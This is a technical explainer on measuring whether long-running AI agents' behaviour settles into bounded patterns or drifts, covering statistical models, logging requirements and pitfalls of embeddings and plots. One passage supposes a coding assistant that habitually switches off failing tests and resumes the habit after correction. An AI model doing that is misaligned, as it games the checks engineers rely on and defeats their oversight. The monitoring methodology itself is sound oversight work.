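# How to tell whether an AI agent's behaviour settles into a bounded pattern or drifts at random

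## What does it mean for an agent's behaviour to settle or to wander?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Some agents run for weeks, and their behaviour can change over that time even though nobody retrains the model. The change may stay slight, so that the agent keeps returning to its usual way of working. Or small random changes may add up until two copies that started out identical have little in common. To tell these cases apart, researchers use ideas from the statistics of random processes and from dynamical systems, the mathematics of systems whose next state depends on their current one.

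A coding assistant that maintains one company's software might rewrite a file of notes after each task (which tests are slow, how heavily the team likes its code commented) and read that file before the next one. This makes it an *agent loop*, a system in which a language model's output goes back into its next input, directly or through memory and tools. The simplest loop has neither notes nor tools. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) represents it as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text at step t and F means putting that text into a fixed prompt and running the model on the result.

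The assistant's *state* is everything that can affect its next step: the text the model can currently see, the stored notes, and the condition of its tools and the code. Nobody measures all of that, so an experimenter picks an *observable*, some part or summary of behaviour to measure at each step. It can be a plain number, such as comment lines per hundred lines of code, or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The values an observable takes over one run form a *trajectory*, and the number of steps the experimenter observes is the *horizon*.

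The *context-update rule* determines how much of the past reaches the next step by deciding what the next input keeps, drops or overwrites. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) studies this rule separately from the model, because a model receives a different history when each reply is added to a growing transcript than when the latest reply replaces everything before it. The coding assistant combines the two, overwriting its notes but keeping the code.

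An *attractor* is a limited region of behaviour that runs enter from a range of starting points and return to after small disturbances. Its *basin* is the set of starting states that lead to it. Suppose the assistant ends up writing about 20 comment lines per hundred whether its first notes asked for 10 or 30, and returns to about 20 after an unusual task that needed 40. The region around 20 is then an attractor, and both sets of first notes lie in its basin. Published usage is often looser. Tacheny uses the term for the centre of any stretch of a run whose texts stay close enough together, without requiring that the run return after a disturbance. A run that is only moving slowly can pass that test for quite a while.

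### Two models of a single score

Let x(t) be the assistant's comment share after task t, and suppose for now that it stays well away from 0 and 100. The simplest model of wandering is the random walk:

x(t+1) = x(t) + noise

The noise averages zero, has the same variance σ² at every step (the *step variance*), and is independent from one step to the next. An assistant would behave like this if it took the habits in its current notes as given, changed them slightly because of some accident of the latest task, and wrote the result back without keeping a record of earlier comment shares.

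Now give it something that does not change, say a style guide that it rereads before every task, or a habit from training that is stronger than the notes. The score then has a level m to go back to:

x(t+1) = m + φ(x(t) − m) + noise, with φ between 0 and 1

φ is the fraction of the current deviation that remains after each step. At φ = 0.95, the assistant corrects a twentieth of its deviation at each task, a change that hardly anyone reading its code would notice. Statisticians call this pulled-back process a first-order autoregressive process.

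On a single plot of x against t the two can look much the same. Many runs together give a better view. Start a large number of copies from the same state, let chance in the sampling of words take them apart, and at each step compute the variance of x across the copies. This is a measure of *between-run dispersion*, how far apart separate runs of one set-up are at the same step. (*Within-run movement*, how far one run travels between two of its own steps, is a separate quantity.)

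For the random walk the calculation takes a line. After t steps, x(t) is the starting value plus t independent pieces of noise, and variances of independent pieces add, so

variance after t steps = tσ²

It grows at a constant rate for as long as the run lasts. This kind of change, in which random steps accumulate and nothing pulls the behaviour back, is called *diffusive drift*.

In the pulled-back process each step does two things to the spread. It multiplies every deviation by φ, which multiplies the variance by φ², and it adds fresh noise with variance σ². If V(t) is the variance across runs,

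V(t+1) = φ²V(t) + σ²

All copies start at the same value, so V(0) = 0. Then V(1) = σ², V(2) = σ²(1 + φ²), V(3) = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴), and so on. This is a geometric series, and its sum is

V(t) = σ²(1 − φ^(2t)) / (1 − φ²)

As t grows, φ^(2t) shrinks towards zero and the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²). At that plateau, the pull removes exactly as much variance per step as the noise adds. *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) unrolls the recursion in the same way. Vamoș, Şoltuz and Crăciun (2007), in *Order 1 autoregressive process of finite length*, derive the formulas for both processes and connect them by noting that the early period of growth gets longer as φ approaches 1 and never ends at φ = 1. The plateau also rises without limit as φ approaches 1, so a random walk is the limiting case of a pulled-back process.

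With φ = 0.95 and a step variance of 1, the numbers come out as follows.

| Step | Variance across runs, random walk | Variance across runs, pulled-back process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 10.3 |

At step 5, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which measures typical distance from the average) is 2.2 without the pull and 2.0 with it, a difference too small to detect with a handful of runs. By step 50 it is 7.1 without the pull and 3.2 with it, and a modest number of runs would show the difference. The pull acts from the first task, but it takes about 20 steps, the *relaxation time* at this φ, to shrink a disturbance to about 37% of its size. For embeddings, which are lists of numbers, the counterpart of these variances is the *mean squared displacement*, the average squared distance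 travelled over a given number of steps.

The variance across runs levels off whatever common value the copies start from, but the average across runs also shifts over time if that value is not m. If all the copies start 10 units above m, with φ = 0.95 as before, their average falls by 2.3 units in five steps, 4.0 in ten and 9.2 in fifty. Over ten steps this looks like a steady trend, but the average is only approaching its resting level, m.

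### Patterns that fit neither model

Agents can do plenty of things that are neither of these, and forcing every run into one box or the other will misclassify them.

*Directed drift* is change that keeps moving the same way. If we add a constant 0.3 to every step of the random walk above, the average moves 3 units after 10 steps, about as much as chance alone moves a typical run. After 100 steps it has moved 30 units, against a chance spread of 10. The constant doesn't change the variance across runs, so between-run dispersion alone doesn't reveal the drift. Dispersion can be even more misleading when all copies stay close to a common level that is itself moving, because it levels off while the whole group keeps drifting.

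Drift can easily arise in notes that an agent repeatedly rewrites. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that each pass works on text that earlier passes have already condensed, and it reports findings that memories degrade when language models continuously update them. It recommends keeping the raw record and regenerating the notes from it, which gives the process a fixed reference. The author runs a system built this way but acknowledges having no comparison showing that it works better than incremental rewriting.

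A set-up can also have several attractors. Suppose half the assistant's copies come to comment heavily and half sparsely, at 10 units above and 10 below the average. The variance across runs climbs past 100 and stays there, and the average describes none of the runs, even though each copy may be settled. Kaplanski grouped the final texts of 30-step loops into a handful of clusters and compared pairs of undisturbed runs with the same prompt. In the main setting, where each new text was added to the end of the transcript, about 35% of the pairs finished in different clusters. He calls this the *stochastic floor*, the rate at which sampling randomness alone separates two undisturbed runs. Several attractors would produce such a rate, but so would one broad cloud of end points that the clustering algorithm had divided, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

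Then there are cycles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own paraphrases for 15 rounds and found that each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds before more than its immediate predecessor. Somebody who compared only neighbouring steps would see constant change and might conclude that the text was wandering. Comparing every second step brings out the alternation. (A negative φ also makes a score jump from one side of its average to the other, but there the alternation dies away unless fresh noise keeps it going, whereas a true cycle sustains itself.)

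Rare jumps are harder to catch. A run may stay in one region for a long time and then move to another in a single step. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, that managed its own notebook about a user. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5. By session 50 the notebook had 126 notes, so an experimenter who tracked only the number of notes would have recorded a disturbance followed by a full recovery. But the user's preferred cosmetics brand was permanently lost from the notebook, and the agent named a rival brand when asked. One case cannot establish that the notebook had two attractors, but it does show that the conclusion can depend heavily on which observable is tracked, and that a stable stretch does not rule out a later jump. If a jump has a 1% chance of happening at each step, 74% of 30-step runs will contain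 none. If there are many regions to jump between, the jumps can also add up to a random walk, so the same agent can be settled over a day and diffusive over a month.

The last pattern is wide scatter with no memory. When φ is 0, every value is a fresh draw around m. The variance reaches its plateau at the first step and stays there, so the process is stable even though successive values may lie far apart. Tacheny ran a loop that prompted the model to summarise a sentence and then negate its main idea. Over 50 steps, the similarity between neighbouring sentences mostly moved between 0.2 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and no cluster formed. He classes the loop as exploratory, which he describes as unbounded divergence. But large steps are not evidence that the spread is growing, and a single trajectory of this kind fits memoryless scatter about as well as it fits wandering.

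Independent random scatter around a fixed level can also look like a gradual pull towards that level. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured at each turn of a conversation how far a model's word-by-word probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that was given the user's goal. They then fitted the line change = a + b × current level to the changes from one turn to the next, and treated a negative b as evidence of a restoring force. In the notation used here φ = 1 + b, so values drawn independently at each turn give φ = 0 and b = −1. Without reminders of the goal, their estimates of b were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, which correspond to φ of 0.04, −0.05 and −0.43. These estimates are evidence against a random walk, though conversations of eight to ten turns limit how strong that evidence can be. They only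 weakly support a gradual pull, because in two of the three fits the level at one turn barely predicts the level at the next. A fourth fit, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, gives b = −2.44, which would mean that deviations change sign and grow by 44% every turn. That is a good reason not to take slopes from such short series literally.

### Why a bounded score proves little

Many scores have a minimum and a maximum, which limit how far their variance can grow. Suppose a reviewer rates the assistant's work from 1 to 5, and the true rating follows a random walk that starts in the middle of the scale, has a step variance of 0.05 and bounces back at either end. The variance across runs rises at first, is nearly flat by step 60, and levels off at 1.33, the variance of ratings spread evenly over the whole scale. It levels off even though nothing in the agent pulls the rating toward any value. A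 plateau is therefore evidence of settling only if it is well below the variance that the limits of the scale would produce on their own.

Embeddings have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Tacheny, like many others, scales every embedding to length 1, so all texts lie on the surface of a sphere and no two can be more than 2 units apart. Movement on that surface cannot be literally unbounded, so a run's distance from its starting point will still level off even when the run no longer has any relation to that point.

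Settled behaviour isn't necessarily good either. In Dongre and colleagues' fits, divergence settled at 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1 itself, so Llama's behaviour was stable but far from the reference. Kaplanski points out that false claims can be as stable as true ones, because closeness between embeddings doesn't depend on whether the text is correct. The coding assistant might settle into switching off any test that fails and return to the habit each time somebody corrects it, which would be harder for engineers to deal with than an assistant that drifted out of the habit.

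### What turns on the answer

Suppose the copies start at m and the company can accept a comment share within 10 units of that starting point. With the example's numbers and bell-shaped noise, about 0.2% of pulled-back copies are outside that range at both step 50 and step 500. Of the random walkers, 16% are outside at step 50 and 65% at step 500. A pulled-back copy will also leave the range at some point if it runs long enough, but it will return. Running a settled agent for longer therefore creates more chances for something to go wrong, but doesn't widen the range of its likely behaviour. A wandering agent needs a tighter limit on how long it runs, or a periodic reset.

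Early checks also tell a tester different things about the two processes. Suppose a check at step 10 finds one copy 4 units above its starting level. If the process is pulled back with φ = 0.95, the best forecast for step 50 is 0.5 units above, give or take 3.2, so the early reading barely affects the forecast. For a random walker, the forecast is still 4 units above, give or take 6.3. With enough early data, the tester can learn the long-run range of the process that is pulled back and then rely on it, but for the random walker early data fix only the centre of a range that keeps widening.

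Testing one copy of an agent is also a poor guide to how another copy will perform. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compares playbooks, which are files of lessons that agents write for themselves as they work. With the same nine-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a playbook from one run raised the score by 13.2 points over having no playbook, and a playbook from another run lowered it by 14.0. Two end points are not enough to tell whether the copies are settling into two attractors or diffusing over a wide range, and the remedies differ. If there are two attractors, a team can find out early which one a copy has entered and discard the bad copies. If the copies are diffusing, a playbook that is good today may be harmful after another hundred tasks, so the team has to keep measuring.

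## What must be logged, and how does a log become a trajectory?

An agent's raw log contains prompts, replies, file changes, commands and error messages. A trajectory has only one number, or one list of numbers, per step. To turn a log into a trajectory, an experimenter chooses which part of each step to keep, converts it into numbers, removes differences irrelevant to the question, and puts the results in order. Any of these choices can make a drifting agent look settled, or the reverse. The experimenter can change them later and redo the analysis, but only with data that the program saved.

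### What to record at each step

The most important thing to log is the full input to the model, exactly as the model received it. Inputs rebuilt later from saved replies may be wrong, because loop programs often cut or rearrange text before passing it to the model. In Kaplanski's main setting, the program deleted the oldest text once the transcript exceeded 12,000 characters. With replies of about 600 characters, the opening text would be gone after roughly 20 steps, but someone reading the complete transcript could easily assume that the model still had it.

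If the agent keeps notes, the log must record every write (the text before and after) and every read (which notes went into which input). Reads are easy to forget, but a note has no effect until the agent loads it. A change in the coding assistant's behaviour at task 40 may therefore come from a line it wrote at task 3.

Actions and tool results show what came in from outside. Suppose the assistant starts writing fewer comments in the same week that the company changes its style checker. The change looks like drift unless the log includes the checker's messages, which make the cause obvious. Recorded results also make it possible to replay part of a run on a copy without touching the real code.

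The log should record the model's version and sampling settings at every call, because they can change during a run. Kaplanski warns that a provider can update the model behind a name without notice, and he lists the dated version of each generator he used. In a long run, such an update could look like a jump from one attractor to another. Temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely words, also affects how fast identical copies separate. Kaplanski measured his 35% stochastic floor at a temperature of 0.8 and cautions against assuming the same floor at other temperatures. Tacheny also used 0.8 but set no random seed, so nobody can regenerate his exact texts. Even with a seed, a model running on somebody else's servers may not reproduce the same text, which is another reason to keep every output.

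A log needs to record time in both steps and tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). Suppose an agent's random changes add variance at a constant rate per token, while its replies grow from 200 tokens to 800. The variance added per step then quadruples, so the drift speeds up when plotted against steps but grows steadily when plotted against tokens.

The last item to log is the agent's answers to fixed probe questions, such as "What is the goal of this project?" or "When may you skip a test?" Asking them inside the run adds the questions and answers to the agent's own history, which disturbs the run, possibly by a lot. In Kaplanski's growing-transcript loops, inserting about 40 tokens of text from other runs was enough for half the runs to finish in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. The safer procedure is to save the agent's state, load it into a separate copy, ask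 one question, store the answer and delete the copy. The copy must not have write access to the live tools or memory. Each question should get several fresh copies, because a single answer doesn't show how much the answers vary by chance.

### Choosing an observable

An embedding of the whole reply is the broadest choice, and it can pick up changes that nobody thought to look for. But it mixes subject, style, length and layout, and a small but important change may hardly affect it. If one instruction in the assistant's 500-word plan changes from "run the slow tests" to "skip the slow tests", the two embeddings may be nearly identical.

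A score for stance, tone or goal adherence has the opposite strengths. The tester defines, say, staying on the assigned goal, and a person or another model rates each reply against that definition. The result is easy to interpret, but it misses anything outside the definition. Raters are also inconsistent, which can make random drift look like settling. If the true score follows a random walk with a step variance of 1 and the rater adds an independent error with a variance of 4, successive changes have a correlation of −4/9, because a reading that is too high is usually followed by a lower one. An analyst could easily mistake these reversals for a pull back to a fixed level. Rating some replies twice gives an estimate of the error. If the rater is a model, rating the whole log at the end with one fixed version avoids confusing a change in the rater with a change in the agent.

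Action frequencies suit agents with tools because they don't depend on wording. One could count how often the assistant runs the tests before it submits a change. But estimating a frequency reliably takes many actions. If the true rate is 30% and each point on the plot summarises 20 tasks, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a move from 25% to 40% is weak evidence that the behaviour changed. For coding agents, Kaplanski also suggests tracking the files touched, the set of tests that pass, the order of tool calls and the category of plan.

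Another option compares the agent's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, with that of a reference model given a suitable input. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/q(w)]

where p(w) is the agent's probability for token w and q(w) is the reference's. If the agent assigns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three tokens and the reference assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, D is 0.19. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The calculation needs probabilities that many providers return only in part or not at all, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens. It also reduces everything to a distance. An agent that went from too terse to too wordy could stay equally far from the reference throughout, and the series would be flat. Dongre and colleagues measured a distance of this general kind, so a stable value there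 does not establish that the replies themselves were stable.

A broad observable and a narrow one fail in different ways, so it makes sense to compute at least one of each and to choose them before looking at the runs.

### What a sliding window does

Single replies can be very short, so researchers often measure a window of recent text. At each step, the window adds the newest reply and drops the oldest. The table below shows the average of the last three scores at each step, using invented scores that fluctuate.

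| Step | Score of the reply | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | |
| 2 | 0 | |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 6 |

Neighbouring replies differ by 5.6 on average, but neighbouring windows differ by only 1.4. The difference is smaller because neighbouring windows share two of their three replies, not because the agent has become steadier.

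If every reply is an independent draw, the correlation between neighbouring windows of w replies is (w − 1)/w. Kaplanski's main observable is the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, which holds six or seven replies. For seven, the correlation is 0.86. Somebody who fitted the pulled-back process from the previous section to such a series would get φ = 0.86 and a relaxation time of about 6.5 steps, even though the underlying replies had no memory at all. (The embedding of joined texts isn't exactly an average of their embeddings, but the overlap has much the same effect.)

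The choice can change a headline result. When Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens into his loops, he counted the effect on a run as lasting if the run changed cluster at once and was still in the new cluster at the end. The share of runs that met this test was 16% with the 4,000-character window and 27% with the last reply alone.

Overlap can also affect measurements that seem to allow for it. Kaplanski measures *recurrence*, the share of pairs of steps at which a run is in nearly the same place, and leaves out pairs up to three steps apart. But in a growing transcript, his window still shares text between steps four to six apart. These make up about a sixth of the pairs he counts in a 40-step run. Leaving out every pair closer than the full window length would solve this. Cutting the run into blocks that don't overlap would too, though that would leave fewer points.

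Windows are useful when the transcript is the agent's memory, because the recent transcript is then closer to the agent's state than its latest sentence is. The single-reply series should still be computed alongside the windowed one, since a window spreads a sudden jump over several steps and can make it look like gradual drift.

### Corrections to embeddings, and their limits

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Many embedding models place all texts within a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine. Tacheny corrects for this with a function fitted to people's ratings of sentence pairs. The function never decreases as the raw cosine rises, and the corrected values have a rank correlation of about 0.86 with human judgements. They are also easier to interpret than raw cosines, because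 95% of the pairs that people rated as highly similar score above about 0.65.

The calibrated scale is suitable for asking whether a person would consider two texts alike, but growth over time is better measured on the raw embeddings. Tacheny argues that the correction cannot affect his conclusions because it leaves the order of similarities unchanged. Order is enough to show that one text is closer to the start than another, but his clusters also require neighbouring texts to have a similarity of at least 0.8, a cut-off that would have to be converted for any other scale. Measuring growth also requires more than order. Suppose the squared distances from the start are 10, 20, 30 and 40 at four equally spaced steps, as in steady diffusion. A function that preserves order could turn them into 10, 16, 19 and 20, which looks like an approach to a plateau.

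Removing topic averages deals with a different problem. Two runs about taxation may resemble each other more than two runs by the same model on different subjects, and this can hide what the runs have in common. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, a study of debates between models, therefore subtract from each embedding the average for its topic:

x(i) = e(i) − average of all e(j) on the same topic

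Here e(i) is the embedding of reply i and x(i) is its centred version. For two replies on the same topic, the average cancels when we take their difference, so x(i) − x(j) = e(i) − e(j). Centring therefore changes only comparisons across topics, not how far a run moves or how far apart runs on the same topic are.

Subtracting each topic's average can make runs appear to share a region when each has only stayed close to its own subject, because the subtraction moves all the subjects to the same place. The average also depends on which runs are in the pool. If one model wrote two thirds of the replies on taxation but one third of those on immigration, the two averages contain different amounts of that model's style, and subtracting them introduces a difference between the topics. Using equal numbers of replies from each model on each topic avoids this.

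Repeating the analysis with another embedding model takes little extra work, since the texts are already in the log. Ko and Geiping report a similar pattern when they do this. Kaplanski tested three embedding models and found recurrence of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.78 in his paraphrasing loop, and 0.29, 0.30 and 0.10 in the loop that continued a growing text. He counts anything above 0.70 as high and anything below 0.40 as low, so recurrence is high in the paraphrasing loop and low in the continuation loop under all three models. But the continuation values differ by a factor of three, and one of the paraphrasing values is barely above the threshold. Part of the disagreement probably arises because he uses a single distance, 0.15, to define "nearly the same place", and that distance can be large in one embedding space and small in another. Two of the three models also come from the same company and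 may well share weaknesses. The check is good evidence that the paraphrasing loop returns to similar texts far more than the continuation loop does, but it does little to support any particular recurrence value.

### Why a two-dimensional plot can mislead

Each embedding has hundreds of numbers, so plotting embeddings in two dimensions requires choosing two axes. Researchers usually choose them by *principal component analysis*. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

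A random walk looks surprisingly orderly in such a plot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps,

position on component k at step t ∝ (1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and that component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. That comes to 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so two axes seem to capture most of what happened.

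This happens because, in a space with that many dimensions, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points of the walk is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. All walks of the same length therefore have almost the same shape and differ only in their rotation, which principal component analysis removes.

Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola. The movement along it is even more misleading than its shape, because the walk appears to slow down at both ends although its speed has not changed. The first component follows a cosine, which is flat at both ends, so the walk covers only about 10% of its range on that component during the first fifth of the run, 31% during the middle fifth and 10% during the last. A viewer would see the run leave one region, cross over and settle in another. If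 the walk continues and the analyst recomputes the components, the apparent resting place moves to the new end.

The plots reveal a pull only when the run is longer than the relaxation time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of the pulled-back process in 10,000 dimensions. At φ = 0.9999 (a relaxation time of about 10,000 steps), the plots were almost identical to those of a random walk. At φ = 0.999 (about 1,000 steps) they began to deviate visibly, and at φ = 0.9 (about 10 steps) they no longer resembled those of a random walk. When the pull is stronger in some directions than in others, the first components mostly pick up the directions with the weakest pull, so an agent that has settled in nearly every direction can still look as if it is drifting at random.

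The theorem covers a single long walk with noise in many independent directions. Agent studies often compute components from many runs together, so the axes partly reflect differences between prompts. Their two-dimensional plots have a different weakness, because they can leave out most of the movement. In Kaplanski's experiments, two components held only 10–15% of the variance for observables made of short outputs and about 25% for longer stretches of context. He also reports lobes that seem to touch in two dimensions but separate in three. He therefore does most of his calculations in ten components. Ko and Geiping use all 384 dimensions for theirs and keep the two-dimensional view for illustration.

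A random walk with the same step sizes is a simple control for a plot of a single run. Reversing each of the run's steps with a probability of one half, then adding the steps up again from the same starting point, produces such a walk. The positions need rescaling to length 1 if the embeddings have that length. If the walk's plot has the same arc, the arc in the original is no evidence of structure.

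### Recovering hidden state from past values

Even a good observable captures only part of the agent's state. Tacheny explicitly does not claim that the embedding space is the true state space of his loops. Past values can sometimes supply what is missing. Suppose the assistant's comment share goes 20, 22, 20, 18, 20, 22, 20, 18. A value of 20 alone isn't enough to predict whether 22 or 18 comes next. Adding the previous value is enough, because 18 then 20 is followed by 22, while 22 then 20 is followed by 18.

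The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this works very generally. Take a deterministic system whose rule of change is smooth and whose state can vary in m independent ways within a bounded region. For almost any smooth observable x, the list

x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−2m)

is different for every state. These 2m + 1 values therefore stand in for the whole state, including the parts that nobody measured, and the path they trace has the same loops and resting points as the real one. The method is known as *delay reconstruction*.

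Language-model agents violate the assumptions in several ways. Their words are sampled randomly, so even a complete description of the state doesn't determine the next value. Noise in the observable also distorts the list. If the readings in the example have a random error with a standard deviation of 3, a true value of 18 reads above 20 about a quarter of the time, and the analyst then predicts the wrong direction. Short runs also yield few long lists. With m = 5, which is very small for an agent, each list has 11 values, so a 30-step run yields only 20 lists, most of which overlap heavily.

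Unlogged memory is the most serious obstacle. If the assistant writes a note at task 3 and doesn't open it until task 40, the comment shares in between contain no trace of it, so the note can't be detected from a list that covers only those tasks. Changes from outside, such as an engineer editing the notes, aren't determined by the agent's earlier state. Delay reconstruction was designed for systems whose state can't be accessed, but an agent's notes are files that the experimenter can copy.

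Delayed values are still useful for checking the log. The analyst predicts the next value from the current one, then from the current one and several earlier ones, and compares the errors on held-out runs. If the earlier values reduce the error, the observable probably leaves out something that affects the next step, comes from overlapping windows, or contains measurement noise.

### A minimum log

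Kaplanski recommends that every study of this kind report, among other things, the model version, the context-update rule, the observable and the stochastic floor. His loops had no tools and no memory apart from their text, so a study of an agent needs to report more. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A thousand calls with inputs of 100,000 tokens take up about 400 megabytes as English text, and much less when compressed, because successive inputs are mostly the same.

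| Item | Minimum record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Starting state, context-update rule, version of the loop program | Once per run and at every change |
| Model input | Full text as sent, including instructions and summaries | Every model call |
| Model output | Full text, plus token probabilities where available | Every model call |
| Model and settings | Dated version, temperature and other sampling settings, output limit, seed | Every model call |
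| Memory | Text before and after each write, and the notes loaded by each read | Every read and write, with a full copy at regular intervals |
| Actions and tools | Command, full result, errors | Every action |
| Environment | Version of the code or data, and changes made by others | At the start and at every change |
| Time | Step number, running total of tokens, date and time | Every model call |
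| Probe answers | Fixed questions, with several answers to each from discarded copies | At fixed intervals, starting before the first step |

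## How does spread grow with time in each case?

An analyst can measure how far a trajectory moves over one step, two steps, ten steps and so on. The number of steps between two readings is the *lag*, k. Biologists make this measurement on films of single molecules and grains moving inside living cells, a method called *single-particle tracking*. They have used it for decades and documented its errors well.

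### Two averages that can disagree

For one run with readings x(0), x(1), …, x(T), the time average of the squared displacement at lag k is

M(k) = average of |x(t+k) − x(t)|² over all t from 0 to T − k

With many runs, the analyst can instead average over runs at a single step:

D(t) = average of |xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(0)|² over all runs i

For a random walk with a step variance of 1, both averages equal the number of steps. For the pulled-back process with φ = 0.95, D levels off at 10.3, the plateau variance calculated earlier, if all copies start at the resting level m. M levels off at 20.5 because both readings deviate from m and their variances add. If the copies start 10 units above m, D levels off at 110, while M in a long run still levels off at 20.5.

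Biologists often take agreement between M and D as a sign that one long run can stand in for many. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Genuine and spurious (non-)ergodicity in single particle tracking*, show that the random walk passes this test although it never settles, and that the pulled-back process settles but fails the test. They recommend instead averaging |x(s+k) − x(s)|² over runs, which measures displacement from a later step s. For the pulled-back process, this average also levels off at 20.5 and matches M once s is several relaxation times into the run.

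If a mismatch remains even then, either the way the runs move changes as they get older or the runs differ from one another. Burov, Jeon and colleagues (2010), in *Single particle tracking in systems showing anomalous diffusion*, analyse a process in which a particle sits still for random waiting times that have no finite average. An agent that nearly always repeats its last plan, and only occasionally adopts a new one, might behave like this. If the number of moves grows as the square root of time, M(k) rises in a straight line, as in an ordinary random walk, but its height depends on the length of the run. A run four times as long gives half the value of M at the same lag. The height also differs between runs, however long they are. When such a process is confined, M never reaches a plateau but keeps rising, so a missing plateau doesn't prove that the behaviour is unbounded.

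### What the exponent shows

Analysts usually summarise the curve by an exponent a, defined by

M(k) ∝ k^a

The slope of log M against log k is a. Doubling the lag doubles M if a is 1, quadruples it if a is 2, and leaves it unchanged if a is 0. The table gives M(k), with the slope at that lag in brackets, for the random walk, the same walk with a constant 0.3 added at every step, and the pulled-back process.

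| Lag | Random walk | Walk with directed drift | Pulled-back process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1.0) | 1.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| 10 | 10 (1.0) | 19 (1.5) | 8.2 (0.8) |
| 100 | 100 (1.0) | 1,000 (1.9) | 20.4 (0.0) |

At lag 1 the three are nearly the same. The directed drift contributes 0.09k² to the displacement and the noise contributes k, so the drift becomes the larger part only beyond lag 11. The pull takes about as long to show. (Memoryless scatter has a slope of 0 from the first lag, because any two readings are equally far apart on average.)

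An exponent of 0.8 can have more than one cause. In the pulled-back process, the exponent passes through 0.8 as it falls to 0, whereas a process with long waiting times can keep an exponent of 0.8, averaged over runs, at every lag. Fitting one straight line to the whole curve hides this difference. Cell biologists sometimes fit several curves to each track and keep the one that fits best. *Dynamic L-type CaV1.2 channel trafficking facilitates CaV1.2 clustering and cooperative gating*, a study of a calcium channel, does this with a formula for drift plus diffusion, a power law, and a curve that rises to a ceiling. The third has the same shape as M for the pulled-back process.

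Overlap between sliding windows also distorts the exponent. If replies are independent and each window covers seven of them, M grows in proportion to k up to lag 7 and then stays flat, which looks like diffusion inside a boundary. The fit should therefore exclude lags shorter than the window.

### Noise that looks like confinement

Measurement noise has the opposite effect and flattens the curve. If each reading has an independent error with variance s², the difference between two readings contains two such errors, so

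measured M(k) = true M(k) + 2s²

In the previous section's example, a rater whose errors have a variance of 4 scores a random walk with a step variance of 1, so the measured spread at lag k is k + 8. Between lags 1 and 10 it rises only from 9 to 18, an average slope of 0.3 on log-log axes, and an analyst who stopped there would wrongly report strong confinement. The slope is 0.8 between lags 10 and 100, and 0.97 between 100 and 1,000. Noise flattens the curve at short lags, while a pull flattens it at long ones, so the two are easy to tell apart only in a long run.

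The remedy is to measure 2s² separately and subtract it. *Single-particle tracking reveals heterogeneous PIEZO1 diffusion*, a study of a membrane protein, estimates the error from chemically fixed cells, in which the particles should not move, so any apparent movement must come from the microscope. The equivalent for an agent is to load one saved state many times, draw a fresh reply from each copy and take the mean squared distance between the replies. This distance estimates 2s² if the agent's habits are stored outside the reply, such as in its notes. In a bare loop like Tacheny's, the latest reply is the whole of the next input, so its random variation is a real step, and subtracting it would remove the drift that the analyst is looking for.

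Even careful fits can be far off. Kepten, Weron and colleagues (2015), in *Guidelines for the Fitting of Anomalous Diffusion Mean Square Displacement Graphs*, simulated thousands of tracks with known exponents and counted how many fits came within 0.1 of the truth. With a true exponent of 0.7, measurement error half the size of a typical step and the best choice of maximum lag, 63% of fits did for tracks of 1,000 points and 36% for tracks of 100. When the error was as large as a step, about 20% did for short tracks, and the average estimate was too low by 0.3 or more. Averaging over many runs reduces the scatter but not this bias. Long lags are also a problem because they leave few independent pairs of readings. A 50-step run contains 11 pairs at lag 40, and all of them share most of their path. Kepten and colleagues also found that the quality of the fit was no help in choosing the range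 of lags.

### The ceiling for embeddings

For embeddings scaled to length 1, it is possible to calculate the height at which a walk with no attractor levels off. The squared distance between two such embeddings u and v is

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Now take a free walk on the sphere that is *isotropic*, meaning that it has no preferred direction. Each step turns the embedding by some angle whose cosine averages r, in a random direction. On average, the sideways part of the step cancels, and what remains of the current position is r times itself. The expected cosine with the starting point therefore shrinks by a factor r at every step and equals r^t after t steps, which gives

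expected squared distance from the start = 2(1 − r^t)

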